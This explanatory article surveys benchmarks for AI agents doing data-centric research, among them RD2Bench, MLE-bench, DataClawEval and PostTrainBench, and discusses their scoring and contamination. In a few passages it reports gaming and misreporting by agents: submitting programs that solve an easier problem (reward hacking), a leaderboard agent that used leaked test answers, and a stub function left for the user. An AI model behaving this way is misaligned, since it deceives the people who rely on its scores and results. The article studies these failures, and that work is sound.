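# Benchmarking AI agents on open-ended, data-centric research and development

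## What data-centric research and development is, and how agents are tested on it

Data-centric research and development (R&D) is work in which data is the main source of new ideas and decisions, and progress comes from repeated experiments on that data. Examples include a fund searching market records for signs of future prices and a laboratory improving a language model by changing its training examples. People who do this work usually start with a goal, data and a limited budget rather than a well-posed question. They try something, look at the results and try something else. Since 2023, researchers have been giving this work to AI agents and building tests to measure how well the agents do it.

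### Agents, checkpoints and held-out tests

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce and transform language. On its own it only returns text, but it becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that lets it act. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that the word "agent" has no widely accepted definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, work through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, for instance by creating files, with little or no human oversight. This definition fits the systems discussed here.

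An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the software around the model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the scaffold as a loop that gives the model a record of the work so far, runs any commands in the model's reply, adds the output to the record and repeats. Any score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare different systems. Many benchmarks in this field have one AI system improve another, so describing them requires a few terms from machine learning. A model's parameters are the numbers it has learned from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. A held-out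 test is a set of questions that the trainers keep out of the training data, so that a model cannot score well by memorising the answers.

Rank and colleagues print a condensed log of one run in which all of these appear. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5 running in the scaffold Claude Code, had ten hours on a single graphics processor (GPU) to raise the score of Gemma 3, a small Google model, on HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. At the start, Gemma solved none of the 20 exercises the agent tried it on. The agent searched the web for training examples, wrote a fine-tuning script with a filter to remove examples that matched HumanEval's own exercises, and began training on about 203,000 examples. Almost six hours later, the training hit a time limit at 38% complete. With less than four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples. After the agent tracked down a missing configuration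 file, the new checkpoint solved 28.7% of 150 exercises. A last round on 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The run took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in model fees.

In this run, Claude is the researcher agent being tested, and Gemma is the target model. Nobody told the agent which data to use, how much to use, or what to do when the first plan failed.

HumanEval was only weakly held out, though. The agent could not train on the exercises, but it could score its checkpoints on them during the run and use the results to guide its next steps. A search guided by one score tends to overfit to that score. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a hidden evaluation, a second test drawn from different material. The agent never sees this test, which is run only on the checkpoint with the best visible score.

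### A definition, with investment as the example

The definition of data-centric R&D goes back to a 2023 paper by Yang, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia, *Leveraging Large Language Model for Automatic Evolving of Industrial Data-Centric R&D Cycle*. The paper applies the term where data is "the primary source of innovation and decision making" and lists three characteristics of such work. Most of the activity revolves around a large amount of data that has already been collected and organised. Getting anything out of the data depends heavily on domain knowledge. Specialist tools exist for running experiments on the data and analysing the results.

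Their example is quantitative investment, which means choosing investments with mathematical models. The data are records of prices, trading volumes and company accounts. The knowledge includes ideas such as momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a while. The tool is Qlib, the group's open-source platform, which covers everything from data processing to live use of a strategy. A researcher starts from what a client wants, picks a dataset and a model that predicts some key variable, and builds a trading strategy on the predictions. The researcher then runs a backtest, which replays the strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned, and uses the result to come up with the next idea.

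*QRAFTI* (Lim, Muthuraman and Sury, 2026) adds stages to this outline, including cleaning the data, adjusting for risk and checking for data-mining bias. Data-mining bias is the HumanEval problem in finance, because anyone who tries a thousand rules on the same price history will find one that would have made money.

By 2026 the term often has a narrower sense. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses "data-centric researcher agent" for an agent that forms a hypothesis about why a target model fails, creates training data based on that hypothesis, and revises the data after seeing how the retrained model performs. The 2023 definition fits this only loosely, because the agents receive example tasks and public code repositories but no ready-made training corpus, so they have to make much of the data they work with.

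### The formal model

Yang and colleagues also put the process into symbols, and most later benchmarks are easier to compare with their notation in hand.

The process begins with a user's intention, *i*. In one test request, a user whose computer has no GPU asks for a portfolio of US shares with the highest excess return (the return above the market's). The agent has to turn this intention into a target metric, *yᵢ*, and a set of constraints, *Cᵢ*. Here the metric is excess return, and one constraint rules out models that need a GPU.

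Next the agent proposes an experiment, which the model treats as an action *a* from a space of possible actions:

*A = D × M × E*

*D* contains ways of handling data, such as loading a file or rescaling its values. *M* contains ways of modelling, and *E* contains ways of evaluating. The multiplication sign means that every action combines a choice from each. For example, two plans in the paper's appendix use the same ready-made Qlib data module and the same prediction model with default settings, and measure the same things, but only one rescales the data first. They differ only in *D*, so a difference in their results is evidence about rescaling.

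Running the experiment gives *y = f(a)*. The function *f* is the whole industrial system that executes the program, and *y* is a list of numbers, because a single backtest yields the return, the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) and other measures. Nobody can write *f* down, so the only way to learn about it is to run experiments. Each one takes so much effort that few pairs of action and result are known.

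Those pairs go into a store of knowledge, *K*, which grows with each round:

*Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ ∪ {(a, y)}*

The aim is to find the action within *Cᵢ* that does best on *yᵢ* in a limited number of trials, so the hard part is choosing the next experiment. An agent can exploit, by staying close to what has worked, or explore, by trying something that would teach it more because the outcome is uncertain. Yang and colleagues add that an experiment may be worth running because it could help with a future task. In their case study, the agent had already looked at missing values, rescaling and data splitting, and it chose to test clipping outliers, which it had not yet explored.

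Yang and colleagues treat Bayesian optimisation as a special case. This method estimates an unknown function from a handful of trials and uses the estimate to pick the next trial. It searches a regular space of numerical settings, whereas an action here can be a new piece of code.

Two features of the notation matter for benchmarks. First, *f* is an ordinary function, so the same action always gives the same result. Real training is partly random, and one of the paper's test plans includes a reminder to set the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) so that two experiments remain comparable. Second, *E* is part of the action, so the agent helps decide how its work is judged. That is natural for an investment researcher, who must decide which years to backtest on, but in a benchmark it would let the agent pick a lenient test.

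Tasks can be distinguished by their constraints. Yang and colleagues mention a user who keeps the dataset fixed and searches for the best model. Meng and colleagues do the reverse, as do Yuan and colleagues. Both groups fix the target model, the evaluation and nearly all of the training procedure, and leave the data to the agent. Rank and colleagues fix the target model and the evaluation but leave nearly everything else open.

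### Four questions and a first test

From this model Yang and colleagues draw four research questions, which amount to the first list of what a benchmark for such work should measure:

1. **Understanding.** How well does a language model grasp the requirements of the domain? In the notation, do *yᵢ* and *Cᵢ* match the user's intention *i*?
2. **Ideas.** Can it propose ideas that use existing knowledge and are also worth exploring for new information? The measure is the best action it finds within a limited number of trials.
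3. **Tools.** Can it work with the specialist tools and schedule experiments on them? The proposed experiments have to fit what the tool can run.
4. **Transfer.** Can it use experience from earlier projects to meet new requirements? The measure is again the best action within a few trials, but now *K* comes from tasks with other goals and constraints.

A good final result does not show that an agent understood the request. For the user without a GPU, ordinary prompting of GPT-4 noted only the missing GPU. The group's own agent, Arda, also inferred that deep learning was out of reach and that the S&P 500 index could stand in for the US market. The experts who graded the answers scored GPT-4 at 0.7 and Arda at 1.0 on the constraints. An agent that misses an unstated requirement can still produce a profitable backtest for a portfolio the user cannot run. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) makes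 the same point about a later generation of finance agents, whose good returns and error-free execution do not establish that they interpreted the request properly.

Yang and colleagues then tried out the questions by comparing Arda with two ways of prompting the model directly, one with worked examples and one that also had it reason step by step. They used ten requests to test understanding, the same ten to test ideas, twenty plans to test tools, and five cases each to test ideas and transfer once some experience had accumulated. Domain experts gave most of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any experience had accumulated, Arda averaged 0.967 overall, against 0.802 and 0.831 for the two kinds of prompting.

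These figures are weak evidence. Direct prompting already scored 0.93 on understanding, which left almost no room for improvement. For ideas after several rounds, the main results list Arda at 0.85 with its knowledge store and 0.82 without it, but the appendix reverses the two numbers. Every method ran on the same version of GPT-4, so the test could compare scaffolds but not models. It also evaluated each stage separately, because general-purpose agents of the time, such as AutoGPT, had trouble completing the whole cycle.

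Yang and colleagues saw that an agent could raise its success rate on the tools question by submitting a program that runs but solves an easier problem than the one assigned. They found no general way to catch this automatically and had experts check the work. Later benchmarks have the same problem, now called reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended work.

### Why automatic model tuning covers only part of this

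Automated machine learning (AutoML) existed long before language-model agents. It aims to turn a raw dataset into a usable model without an expert, largely by searching for the best configuration. Yang and colleagues consider AutoML only a part of R&D, for three reasons. First, it mostly starts from a well-defined problem and does not consider what the user needs. Second, it tends to neglect experience from earlier tasks, which R&D builds on. Third, it searches over structured parameters, such as the depth of a decision tree, whereas R&D involves writing code and configuring systems, for which there is no such list of options.

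The contrast describes the AutoML of 2023 better than its successors. *AgentX* (2026) surveys the field and describes systems built on language models that invent meaningful features from background knowledge, write their own code, and coordinate the work from data processing to verification. Some also keep a memory across experiments. AutoML is therefore largely no longer limited to structured actions, and it is starting to accumulate experience.

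### Two complaints

In April 2024, five of the seven people behind the 2023 paper joined four others on a benchmark called RD2Bench. In *Towards Data-Centric Automatic R&D*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) approach the subject differently. They stress that machine-learning models are black boxes, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which method will succeed, and the number of experiments grows beyond what people can manage. They also had two criticisms of how others were testing agents for this work.

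Chen and colleagues wrote that most studies gave agents "clear and fixed questions and backgrounds". SWE-bench, for example, hands the agent a code repository and a reported problem to fix. Other tests covered reading comprehension or tool use separately. Chen and colleagues objected that an agent may do well on separate tests and still fail at a task that combines the abilities. For example, it may extract a method correctly from a report and program well, but fail because it picks the wrong column of data.

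Their other complaint was that existing R&D tasks "may be too general" to give a useful signal. In the same passage, they cite the 2023 paper as an attempt to formalise the process that had left the community without an easy-to-use benchmark. One request in the 2023 paper comes from a user who wants to earn money on the Chinese stock market and thinks momentum is a good way to do it, and there is no correct answer to compare against. A bad backtest may be due to a misread request, a poor idea, a bug or the market, and the backtest result doesn't show which.

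Chen and colleagues somewhat overstated how little earlier work existed in the field. They do not cite MLAgentBench (2023), which already had agents edit code, train models and inspect the output. But *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) classes MLAgentBench as a test of machine-learning experimentation in general, with data as only part of the task.

It is hard to address both complaints at once, because letting an agent choose what to try makes its work harder to score. RD2Bench stayed closer to fixed questions, which are easier to score. Agents rebuilt published formulas and models, and the results were compared with reference versions made by hand. Microsoft Research Asia's *RD-Agent*, which describes an open-source tool the laboratory built later, divides the work into research, which proposes ideas, and development, which implements them. It describes RD2Bench's tasks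 as input for the development agent. The ideas in those tasks come from published reports and papers, so the benchmark does not settle the 2023 question about an agent's own ideas.

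## How open-ended tasks differ from tasks with fixed questions

In a fixed-question task, the designers settle the question, the background and the correct answer before the agent starts. In an open-ended task, the agent gets a goal, some materials and a budget, and chooses what to try. Most real benchmarks fall between the two, because the designers make some of the project's decisions and leave the rest to the agent.

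### One customer table, three tasks

Suppose a phone company has a table of 10,000 customers that lists each customer's plan, monthly spending, support calls, closing fee and whether they cancelled. Two of the columns can mislead. The billing system wrote −1 wherever it had no spending figure, and only customers who have already cancelled have a closing fee.

The company could use this table to set a question whose answer is one number, a prediction contest, or a task to improve an existing model by changing the data in any way.

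| | Question | Prediction contest | Improving a model through its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The company asks what basic-plan customers spend per month on average | The company asks which of 2,000 customers cancelled | The company wants better forecasts; the agent works out what is wrong with the current ones |
| Background | Meaning of each column, perhaps including −1 | Column descriptions, scoring rule, file format | The training program and the model's current score |
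| Data | One table | One table, already split into training and test rows | The table, plus anything the agent finds, corrects or writes |
| What the agent may change | Its own calculation | Features, model and training method | The training data only |
| Correct answer | One number | A true outcome for each customer, but no known best score | None |
| Feedback | Error messages | Error messages, plus any test the agent builds from the training rows | A new score after each retraining |
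| End of the work | The agent submits a number | The agent submits its predictions or time runs out | The agent stops or the budget runs out |

The question is good at exposing specific mistakes. If 900 of 1,000 basic-plan customers spend £40 on average and the other 100 have −1 in the spending column, the correct answer is £40.00, but an agent that averages every row gets £35.90. The task tests whether the agent follows a rule if the question explains the −1, and whether it notices the problem if the question doesn't. Without the explanation, the designers have to make sure that no other reading is defensible. Neither version can show whether the agent would have thought to look at spending without being asked.

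The prediction contest covers more of the work, since two very different programs can both do well. Its score could be the chance that the model ranks a random customer who cancelled above a random one who stayed, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The closing fee appears only after a customer has left, so an agent that uses it will score close to 1 with a model that is useless in practice. The contest also doesn't test whether the agent would have chosen to predict cancellations at all.

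In the improvement task, the company's model scores 0.71 on customers from the following month, who have no closing fee yet. The agent has to discover that the model learned to rely on the closing fee column. It might remove the column, mark the −1 values as missing, retrain and reach 0.74. This tests diagnosis, which the other two tasks mostly don't test. Scoring the model on a later month exposes its reliance on the closing fee, and a contest scored on later customers would expose it too. But a gain of 0.03 is hard to interpret. Nobody knows whether 0.80 was possible, some of the gain may come from randomness in training, and an agent that checks the same score after every change may have overfitted to it. Addressing these problems requires repeated runs, a simple method for comparison and a hidden evaluation.

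The improvement task is also narrower than the contest in one respect, because the agent can't change the model. A task can be more open than another in some respects and less open in others, so any ranking of benchmarks by openness is rough. Even in the improvement task, the company has already decided that forecasting cancellations is worthwhile. A manager who says only that too many customers are leaving lets the analyst make that decision too.

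### Where existing benchmarks fall

Tests of single steps are close to tasks with fixed questions. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks drawn from 44 peer-reviewed papers in four scientific disciplines and checked by nine subject experts. Each task calls for one self-contained Python program. With three attempts per task, the best agent solved 32.4%. Knowledge supplied by experts raised this to 34.3%, or two more tasks. The models tested are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

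*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) kept the fixed answers but made the analyses much longer. Its 68 tasks were built from public notebooks on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests and datasets. They contain 2,225 requests, about 33 each, and a request often depends on results from many turns earlier. In one analysis of Netflix's market opportunities, the user asks at turn 24 about the current top markets, but the question uses the scores from turn 12, before the user introduced a penalty. The agent has to keep track of these earlier results and changes, but the user still chooses every question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.45% correctly. Xu and colleagues chose questions with checkable numbers and acknowledge that these only partly cover open-ended insight.

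With industrial requests, the agent has to find more of the background itself. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks made from code that professional engineers had written to move and reshape company data. The agent reads a request, inspects the tables, works out how they fit together, and writes and runs a program that produces a new table.

The original requests no longer existed, so the team had a language model infer them from the code and invent matching input tables. Experts then deliberately introduced errors into the code. If the faulty version produced the same output as the original, the team revised the input tables, because they could not be used to distinguish correct code from faulty code. In most tasks, 70% of the score depends on the output and 30% on how the agent worked, including whether it explored the data and checked its results. Sixteen models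 ran in the same scaffold, once per task. GPT 5.5 came first with 74.9 out of 100, the top six were within two points of one another, and the lowest scored 60.3.

*AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed questions with modelling tasks. Of its 344 tasks, 102 come from the businesses of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. A language model drafted the other 242, which use public datasets, and experts refined them. In one task, similar to the customer question above, the agent computes monthly figures from a table of loan records, and the instructions include rules for missing values. In others, it builds a predictive model, which the benchmark scores by its error. Every task has a reference solution. The best combination of model and scaffold, Kimi K2.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 48.8%.

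*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) consists of 75 past Kaggle prediction contests and gives agents 24 hours and one GPU for each. The agent submits a file of predictions, and a program compares its score with those of the people who entered the original contest. The main metric is the percentage of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal, which in large contests means finishing in the top 10%. Agents can check their file's format as often as they like, but the check returns no score, so they have to build their own test from the training data.

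Chan and colleagues acknowledged that Kaggle contests supply a clear problem, clean data and a metric, whereas in real AI research "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". PostTrainBench is more open-ended, while RD2Bench, in which agents rebuild published methods, is closer to a task with a fixed question.

### How far MLE-bench scores have risen

In 2024, the best agent in the *MLE-bench* paper, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. In April 2026, the top entry on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* leaderboard scored 77.78%, but OpenAI marked it because the entry's developers had reported that their agent used leaked test answers. The best unmarked entries scored 61.33%. In August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reported 70.22%, against 65.30% for the best earlier system in its comparison.

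The rise since 2024 is real, but small differences near the top mean little. ScienceFlow had access to two GPUs, and Huawei's team estimates it would have reached 63.56% with one. *Praxist* (2026) describes another agent tested on all 75 contests. Its developers did not compare it with the public leaderboard because the entries there follow different conventions.

Medal counts can also rank agents differently than average position does, because an entry just below the medal threshold counts the same as an invalid file. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that, on 17 of the contests, the ordinary AIDE agent won gold twice as often as a variant called Fusion (11.8% against 5.9%). But Fusion submitted valid predictions more often, and its average position among the human entrants was 10.4 percentile points higher.

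### Testing the trade-off

The evidence only partly supports the usual contrast between fixed-answer and open-ended tasks. In that contrast, fixed-answer tasks are easy to grade and reproduce but leave out the choice of problem, while open-ended tasks include more of that choice and are harder to score.

Tasks with fixed answers are easy to grade but take a lot of work to write. Sun and colleagues put more than 1,560 hours of human work into their 344 tasks, or about four and a half hours each. Chan and colleagues avoided much of this work by using contests that Kaggle had already designed, but running an agent once through all 75 contests takes 1,800 GPU hours. It takes this long because agents can train models for a day at a time, and an open-ended benchmark with the same time limit would also need a lot of GPU time.

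A fixed answer also makes the grading repeatable, but the agent may still do something different each time. Meng, Xu and colleagues ran four models three times on each task. Tencent's Hy3 averaged 70.49 when they took its best run on every task and 43.73 when they took its worst. It solved about 76% of the tasks at least once but only 49% all three times. Repeating a single run could therefore produce a very different score.

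Scores on tasks with fixed answers can also be hard to interpret. On DataClawEval, GLM 5.2 ranked eleventh with 68.8, largely because 22 of its 100 runs reached the time limit and scored zero. With timed-out runs excluded, its average was the highest of any model. That comparison probably overstates GLM 5.2's relative performance, because the runs that timed out may have been on harder tasks. Still, judging whether the model can write correct data programs requires a different number from judging whether it will finish on time.

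An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, partly because the scaffold influences when the agent stops. In the *MLE-bench* experiments, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which kept prompting it to improve its work. It won medals in 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts with two general-purpose scaffolds, where it often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 46.7% in the scaffold Smolagents but 31.6% in Codex, where it frequently stopped without producing a solution.

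Fixed answers can also leak. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark it had released 18 months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to growing contamination, which means that test material has entered the models' training data. In *MLE-bench*, some of the contest files themselves reveal the answers. In one contest, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, but a column naming the giver reveals the outcome. OpenAI lists several such faults but has postponed fixing them to keep existing scores valid.

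In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested for contamination by rewriting all 75 contest descriptions to make them hard to recognise. GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. That is reassuring about GPT-4o, but later models may have trained on far more Kaggle material. Open-ended tasks offer only partial protection against contamination. They have no single solution to memorise, but an agent can still train on the questions used to score its work.

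### Language models as judges

Language models are often used to grade open-ended work that has no reference answer, such as a research plan. Meng, Xu and colleagues tested this approach on DataClawEval, where programs had already scored the agents' work by running their code and checking the results. They gave GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the grading rules for each task and had each model score Claude Opus 4.8's 100 outputs three times.

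The judges' scores were too high. The rule-based programs gave the outputs 74.3 on average, while GLM gave them 82.1 and DeepSeek 84.4. On one criterion, the judges awarded nearly three times the maximum number of points. Their scores also changed when they graded the same output again. The standard deviation for a single task averaged 6.35 points for GLM and 1.99 for DeepSeek, and on GLM's worst tasks it was above 55. Averaging over 100 tasks cancels much of this noise, but if the errors are independent, GLM's average score still has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points, which is as large as the gap between first and second place on the benchmark.

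The judges did worst on programs that process a continuous stream of data, whose behaviour is hard to predict from the code alone. They gave about 17 points to one output that the rule-based program had given 92, and around 90 to two that it had given 17. These errors partly cancelled out, so the judges' averages for this group were only six to eight points too high. The averages alone would not have shown how badly the judges ranked the individual outputs.

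Meng, Xu and colleagues make too strong a claim when they write that the judges more than tripled the score for the agent's working process, from 22.2 to at least 75. The 22.2 is a share of the weighted total (the product's 52.1 brings it to 74.3), whereas the judges' figures are out of 100. The overall scores, which are on the same scale as each other, do show inflation.

Xu and colleagues had much better results on LongDS-Bench with one of the same judges, DeepSeek V4 Pro. There the judge decides whether the agent's answer matches a reference answer. In a blind check, people agreed with 93.11% of its decisions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. The two studies used different tasks and scoring scales, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the most likely explanation is that comparing two answers is easier than reading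 a program and predicting whether it works.

A judge would find an open-ended task harder to score without a reference answer. This is a good reason to measure results directly wherever possible, for example by retraining the target model and testing it. Direct measurement is subject to noise and overfitting, but a persuasive description of the work can't raise the score.

### Single steps before whole workflows

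Chen, Chen and colleagues wanted to temper claims that agents can automate science from start to finish. They argue that an agent must be able to complete every essential task in a workflow before it can automate the whole, so researchers should test the individual tasks first. If an agent can't write the program for one analysis from a published paper, there is little reason to believe it can produce the entire paper. Testing tasks individually also makes failures easier to trace.

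The argument works well for ruling out claims but not for confirming them, an objection RD2Bench had already raised. An agent that completed each step of a ten-step project with 95% reliability would finish all ten only about 60% of the time, assuming that errors were independent and the agent never went back to fix one. Real agents do go back, so this estimate may be too low, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. In 102 of the 292 low-scoring runs that Meng, Xu and colleagues examined, the program finished normally but wrote a table with the wrong contents, which the next step of a longer project would have used.

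In LongDS-Bench, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last. Length alone doesn't explain the whole drop, because later requests also tend to depend on more earlier results. But among the errors Xu and colleagues found to be specific to long tasks, the largest group was turns where the agent's current step was correct but an earlier mistake had made the result wrong. Clearing the agent's stored variables partway through slightly helped runs that had been going badly but substantially hurt those that had been going well.

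Someone also has to list the steps before an agent can be tested on them. The 102 tasks in ScienceAgentBench come from published papers, so researchers had already found a question worth asking and an analysis that could answer it. An agent could pass every task without choosing what to investigate.

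## RD2Bench: rebuilding published methods from real data

*RD2Bench* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model can find a method in a financial report or research paper and write a program that carries it out on real data. The models tested are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The scoring method still matters because it made some differences between models look much larger than they were.

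The benchmark exists in two versions. The first contained 11 financial formulas and the second 27. Both included the same six neural networks.

### What the models had to rebuild

Most of the tasks come from quantitative investment. Researchers in that field publish formulas, called factors, that turn market data into a daily number for each share, which investors use to decide which shares to hold. One of the simplest, PB_ROE, ranks companies by price relative to book value (P/B) and by return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital). It then subtracts the second rank from the first.

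The 27 formulas use three kinds of data, with nine formulas for each: company accounts, daily prices and trading volumes, and high-frequency data, which record trading within the day. Each group has three easy, three medium and three hard formulas. The set consists of nine basic formulas in three variants each. PB_ROE_2 and PB_ROE_3, for example, differ from their basic formula only in dividing the first rank by two or three. A model that can program one variant can probably program the others, so the set is closer to nine independent tasks than 27.

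The other tasks come from six papers on graph neural networks, which process data made up of points and connections, such as molecules. Three describe complete networks (PMLP, LinkX and ViSNet) and three each describe a single layer. Human experts wrote reference code for every formula and network, and the output of that code serves as the correct answer.

### From document to program

The benchmark has two steps. In the first, extraction, software turns the PDF into text, and the model lists the methods it finds there, with everything a programmer would need to know about each one.

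In the second step, implementation, the model receives a formula, an explanation of its variables and a description of the columns in the data file. It has to choose the right columns, write a Python program from scratch and save the output in a specified layout. Chen and colleagues then run the program and compare its output with the reference. They gave each model 20 independent attempts per task, without internet access or human feedback.

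### How the scoring works

For extraction, Chen and colleagues use the F1 score. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's listed items that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the correct items that the model listed:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

F1 scores ranged from 0.69 for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to 0.87 for Meta's Llama 3. The sample was probably tiny. For Llama 3, Llama 2 and Phi-3, one of the two figures used to calculate F1 is a multiple of one eleventh, as recall would be if the reference list had 11 items, the number of formulas in the first version. If so, Llama 3 found ten of the 11 and listed 12 items in all, while Llama 2, with an F1 of 0.86, found nine and listed ten. A difference that small is almost no evidence of which model reads better.

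For the financial formulas there are four measures:

- **Execution:** the share of programs that run without an error.
- **Format:** the share of programs that save their output in the expected layout.
- **Correlation:** the Pearson correlation between the program's values *y\** and the reference values *y*, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship.
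- **Value accuracy:** the share of values that differ from the reference by less than 0.000001.

In symbols, the last two are:

*corr = Σ(yᵢ\* − ȳ\*)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(yᵢ\* − ȳ\*)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]*

*acc = (number of i with |yᵢ\* − yᵢ| < 10⁻⁶) / n*

Correlation is a much looser test than value accuracy. If the reference values are 1, 2 and 3 and the program produces 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is a perfect 1 and the value accuracy is 0. The output might still suit an investor who only wants to rank shares, but the program hasn't reproduced the formula.

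In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues reported both correlation and value accuracy for two variants of GPT-4. On a formula for one-month volatility, each variant's best program had a correlation of 1.000 and a value accuracy of 0.000. Value accuracy exceeded 0.01 on only one of the 11 formulas, where GPT-4-turbo averaged 0.248. The second version still defines value accuracy but doesn't report it, so its main results use correlation, the more lenient measure.

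### A formula that cannot produce its own results

For the neural networks, Chen and colleagues feed random numbers through the model's network and the reference network and compare the results layer by layer. Each layer produces a tensor, which is an array of numbers. One score compares the tensors' shapes (their size along each dimension) and the other compares the numbers in them. Both have the same form, where *δ* is the average absolute difference:

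*S = 1 / (1 + e^δ)*

If the reference layer has the shape 2 × 3 and the model's layer has the shape 2 × 5, the differences are 0 and 2, so *δ* is 1 and the score is 0.27. If the shapes are identical, *δ* is 0 and the score is 0.5, the highest the formula allows. However, the results include many scores of 1.00.

The printed formula therefore can't be the one behind the results. Doubling it would fix the problem, since the score would then run from 1 for a perfect match down towards 0, but the paper doesn't mention a factor of two. GPT-4-turbo's scores on the layer GPSConv are also hard to explain. Its best score for values was 1.00 but its best score for shape was 0.65, even though a tensor with all the right numbers should also have the right shape.

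The final score is a weighted average over the layers, and each layer counts 1.1 times as much as the one before. In a network with three layers, the weights are about 30%, 33% and 37%, so an error near the output lowers the score slightly more than one near the input.

### The main results

The table gives the results for the 27 formulas. Each cell lists the share of programs that ran, the share that matched the format and the mean correlation.

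| Data | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | 72% / 46% / 0.665 | 56% / 10% / 0.323 | 12% / 11% / 0.186 |
| High-frequency | 71% / 6% / 0.522 | 57% / 0% / 0 | 17% / 0% / 0 |
| Prices and volumes | 97% / 62% / 0.518 | 77% / 39% / 0.431 | 6% / 2% / 0.063 |
| All 27 formulas | 80% / 38% / 0.568 | 63% / 16% / 0.251 | 11% / 4% / 0.083 |

The models rank in the order most people would have expected in 2024. The sizes of the gaps between them are less trustworthy, partly because they changed so much between versions. In the first version, only two of GPT-3.5's 220 programs ran, compared with 56% of GPT-4-turbo's. In the second, 63% of GPT-3.5's programs ran, compared with 80% of GPT-4-turbo's. Easier formulas or better prompts may explain the increase.

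On the six neural networks, Llama 3 scored nearly as well as GPT-4-turbo. The average scores for values were 0.64 for GPT-4-turbo, 0.60 for Llama 3, 0.30 for GPT-3.5 and 0.12 for Llama 2. All four models did poorly on ViSNet, the only network that Chen and colleagues rated hard. Fewer than half of GPT-4-turbo's attempts at it ran, and those that ran averaged 0.09.

### How the file layout affected the gap

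The correlation on the high-frequency data is 0.522 despite a format rate of 6%, apparently because the average for each formula includes only the programs whose output matched the format. For example, only one of GPT-4-turbo's 20 programs for the formula liquidity_imbalance matched, and the formula's average correlation is 1.000. A formula with no matching programs counts as zero, so a single match can raise its score from 0 to 1.

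GPT-4-turbo wrote 180 programs for the high-frequency formulas. Of these, 128 ran and ten matched the format. The ten covered five formulas, with an average correlation of 0.94. The other four formulas counted as zero, which lowered the group's average to 0.522.

57% of GPT-3.5's programs ran, but none matched the format, so its correlation for the whole group counted as zero. Some of those programs may have calculated the right values and saved them under the wrong headings, but they can't be distinguished in the results from programs that calculated the wrong values.

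This group alone accounts for 55% of the overall gap between GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5. On the 14 of 27 formulas where both models had at least one usable file, their average correlations were 0.596 and 0.485. That gap of 0.11 is about a third of the overall gap of 0.32. This comparison somewhat favors GPT-3.5 because it leaves out the formulas on which only GPT-4-turbo succeeded. Still, a large part of the overall gap reflects whether a program saved its file correctly at least once.

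The number of attempts may have made this worse. GPT-3.5's rates for individual formulas are all whole tenths, while the other two models' rates include twentieths, which suggests that GPT-3.5 had ten attempts per formula instead of the stated 20. Ten is also the default in RD-Agent's *Benchmark*, the software project's guide to running the test. Fewer attempts make zeros more likely under this scoring rule. A model that formats its output correctly 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, but only a 40% chance in ten.

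A score that treats wrong headings and a wrong formula alike is a poor guide to how useful the model would be. It is fair to require a program to save a file correctly, and other software may well depend on it, but a person could fix the headings in a minute, while a wrong formula might go unnoticed for months. The instructions may also have contributed to the heading errors. The prompt specifies an index of date and financial instrument, while the metric's definition mentions only "datetime" and the factor's name.

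### Why the programs failed

Chen and colleagues read the generated code and found several recurring errors. GPT-4 confused data columns that had similar descriptions, and used trading volume where the formula called for volatility. As a result, it sometimes failed on an easy formula and succeeded on a harder one. When the team added a more detailed description of the data, over 99% of GPT-4's values were correct. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the documentation, which makes the result more encouraging for the model but less informative about its mathematical ability.

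Missing knowledge of finance caused other errors. To calculate growth, GPT-4 used a percentage change where the reference used a plain difference. One formula contained the operation IndNeutralize, described as neutralising a value against groups of companies. A practitioner would know to subtract the industry average from each company's value. GPT-4 wrote an empty function with the right name and a comment asking the user to fill it in.

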